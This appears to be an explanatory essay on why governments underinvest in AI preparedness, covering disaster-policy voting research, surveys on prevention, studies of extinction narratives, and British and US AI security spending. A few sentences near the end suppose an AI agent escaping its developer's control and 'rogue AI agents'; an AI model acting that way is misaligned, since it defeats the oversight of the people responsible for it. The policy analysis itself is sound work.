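*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain, so the researchers asked 24 American experts which approaches looked most promising. The experts' answers help in choosing which approaches to test, but they can't replace the tests.

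Some tests would be cheap. A benefits agency could switch off its AI system for a morning and count the claims that staff decide without it. If they decide 300 instead of the usual 1,500, the agency would need about five times as many caseworkers to keep up during an outage, or a simpler way of paying people until the system is working again. A ministry could ring an AI developer's emergency number on a Sunday night and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop an AI agent.

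## Why do governments underinvest, and does one kind of risk crowd out the other?

Switching off a benefits agency's AI system for a morning would cost little, but it would probably win the minister no votes. Political scientists have studied this problem using natural disasters, because there are decades of records on damage, spending and the elections that followed.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether the president's party did better in American counties when the federal government had spent more there on disaster relief or preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood control and emergency training. The study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and compares each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings.

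Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share in a county, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters rewarded only direct payments, and other relief, such as clearing debris from a whole town, seemed to win no votes.

Federal budgets matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

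### What a dollar of preparedness achieved

This ratio was probably a costly mistake. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles:

Damage avoided: 0.00105 × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million

Extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

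Each extra dollar therefore avoided about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. A levee keeps working in later cycles, though it gradually wears out, and counting those brings the total to about $15.

The estimate is rough, and none of the spending it covers concerned AI. Its margin of error for one cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13, so preparedness returned more than it cost, though perhaps not by a large margin. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less.

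### Why successful prevention is hard to see

When a levee holds, residents don't see the damage it prevented. Disaster relief is much easier to notice because people receive cheques and television crews film the rescues.

The rarer the disaster, the harder it is to see that prevention works. Suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance that a four-year term passes without one is:

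Without the programme: 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

With the programme: 0.995⁴ ≈ 98%

Voters will almost certainly see four years without a catastrophe whether or not the programme exists. Even a century without one would be weak evidence that the programme works, since the chance of that is 61% with the programme and 37% without it. A fraud team, by contrast, can publish its results every month.

Ministers have less reason to prepare for tail scenarios than for likely harms, but much of the preparation for likely harms is invisible too. Few people would thank a minister for replacing an old benefits computer before it failed. Healy and Malhotra found a political bias that favours payments after a harm over work done beforehand, and it applies to both kinds of harm.

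Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters fail to reward a project because it finishes under a different president. Voters didn't reward projects that started and finished within one term either, and they didn't reward larger projects more than small ones. The data did not include news coverage, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't test whether voters hadn't heard about the work.

### Voters may want prevention but not hear about it

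Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think a lack of information is a better explanation than a lack of interest. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and repeated some of the questions with 2,104 people in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Even among people with little trust in government, a clear majority favoured prevention.

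Participants also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

These results are compatible with the election data. The survey told people what each governor had spent, but real voters rarely learn what their governor spent on prevention. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood wall, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

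People may be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness held between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum, so preparedness seems about as popular as other things governments ask voters to approve.

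Publicity may help voters reward spending on preparedness. In the late 1990s, the US federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9% better in these counties between 1996 and 2000 than their record elsewhere would suggest. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001. An earthquake struck near Seattle the same day, and the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

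A disaster can also make preparedness briefly popular. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees and flood walls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but interest clearly faded. A government that wants to fund AI preparedness after an incident may have only a year or two to do it.

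### Why restricting companies can be easier than building resilience

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over restrictions on AI and blame the neglect of resilience on how government works. A resilience programme needs legislators to pass laws and provide money, several agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get warnings and help to hospitals, schools and small businesses. In the United States, many of these people can delay or block the work.

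A president can restrict AI companies with far less help, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Such restrictions are also "morally satisfying", in Kapoor and Narayanan's words, because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

Suppose a programme needs five institutions to act, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing its part. The chance that all five do so is

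0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A measure that needs only the president, with the same 80% chance, is more than twice as likely to happen. But the calculation is too pessimistic for measures that work separately. If hospitals secure their computers and schools don't, patients are still safer.

The number of people who can block a decision explains underinvestment better in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass its budget. It can't be the whole explanation, because British departments have still let more than a quarter of their technology become obsolete. Executive action also has a weakness, since the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing.

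### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI safety work argue that governments neglect present harms partly because warnings about human extinction draw attention away from biased decisions, job losses and disinformation. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, soon after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

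*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI and giving technology executives more influence. It considers separately whether the talk caused each change and whether that change distracts anyone. ChatGPT's success, for example, is a simpler explanation for the investment. But according to the paper, executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms.

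Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split equally between the United States and Britain.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

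The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be due to chance. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

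One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. If reading about extinction does make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

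The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and more concern about one danger means less about the other. But they measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas ministers have to divide a fixed budget and limited time between problems such as bioweapons and benefit errors.

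*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes a similar point. It pairs Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The public might worry about both kinds of harm while officials and research funders favour one.

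### British spending on AI security and on jobs

Britain publishes enough figures for a limited comparison. In its October 2025 research plans, the science and technology department allocated the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation (DSIT, 2025).

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced these sums for AI security:

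| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Laboratory using AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| More money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems | £70 million |
| Cyber defence using AI agents | £60 million |

The items add up to £415 million. The same announcement included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. The security total is about 40 times the annual jobs funding, but that ratio is a poor measure of the government's priorities because the two sums pay for different things. The security money covers laboratories and cyber defences, while the jobs money covers research, not support for people who lose their jobs. That support would come from the benefits system, which already spends billions.

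A fairer comparison is between the £10 million and the AI Security Institute's regular £60 million, because both mainly fund work to find out what AI will do. The six-to-one ratio may still exaggerate the difference in priority, because testing advanced models takes expensive computing and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, while labour economists can often use records the government already collects. But £10 million a year is little for a question that affects most of the workforce.

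The security money can't be counted purely as spending on tail scenarios either. The two cyber programmes, worth £130 million together, should also help against ordinary criminals, and disease surveillance also detects natural outbreaks. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a wider package of around £600 million as largely aimed at health and security threats. None of the five items in the table pays for checking automated decisions in public services, although such decisions have already done a great deal of harm in other countries.

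At these amounts, the two kinds of preparation hardly compete for money. If supporting a displaced worker costs £10,000 a year, as in the earlier invented example, closing the AI Security Institute would free enough to support 6,000 people, while a serious wave of job losses would affect hundreds of thousands.

The institute's closest competitors for money are programmes to develop AI. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute received £240 million over four years, 12% of the £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan. The plan also included up to £500 million for a unit to build up Britain's own AI industry. The October 2026 package also combined security with support for British technology companies, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at more than £700 million. A minister who wanted more money for safety would probably take it from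 this part of the budget before cutting unemployment benefits.

### Changes in what the institutes work on

The institutes' remits provide clearer evidence of crowding out. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters said this was a logical step because security had always been central to the institute's work, according to a summary of the debate in Improve the News' *UK*.

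The United States made a similar change that June, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks. The next month, the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on managing AI risk.

These decisions moved official effort away from bias, a likely harm that is already occurring and was part of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. But Britain kept fraud in its institute's remit, so the decisions didn't simply favour tail scenarios over likely harms. The American changes had more to do with the administration's opposition to regulation and diversity policies than with fear of extinction. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act on biased systems, though they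 don't test advanced models as the institute does.

Extreme risks can also get little official attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scored 684 American federal documents on AI by how well they covered different risks. Only 41 (6%) gave good coverage to the risk that developers or countries will race each other and release unsafe systems, and 63% didn't cover it at all. Documents are a crude measure of attention, since an agency can write about a danger without acting on it, but the result makes it hard to argue that extreme risks have taken over federal policy.

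### Competition for specialists and ministers' time

Even with borrowed money, governments can't quickly find more people who understand how AI systems fail. Someone who can work out why a model rejected thousands of valid benefit claims could probably also help test a model for dangerous behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute, its new cyber centre and any department that checks its own software will therefore want many of the same people. The budgets don't show where these specialists will come from, so how much these bodies will compete for them is unknown. The competition shouldn't affect caseworkers or employment advisers, whose skills are different.

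US spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests that a new danger can displace preparation for an older one. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $1.59 per person on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent $0.53, a fall of two-thirds. Preparedness spending including the fire grants doubled from $1.75 to $3.55, but most of those grants were for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra attribute the change to a shift in priorities towards terrorism.

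The US government spent more on security after the September 11 attacks, but preparation for natural disasters, which are more frequent than terrorist attacks, still suffered. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. This is only one case, and the attacks had killed almost 3,000 people, which no AI disaster has done. If an AI system caused a disaster on that scale, spending on AI security would probably rise sharply, and officials might move staff from fixing benefits software to looking for rogue AI agents.

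Ministers' and legislators' time is just as hard to expand. A parliament can pass only so many laws in a year, so a bill on emergency powers over data centres may delay one on unemployment insurance even if the country can afford both. Governments can reduce this competition by putting related measures into one law. For example, a law on incident reporting could require reports both from an agency that wrongly refuses benefits and from a developer that loses control of an AI agent.
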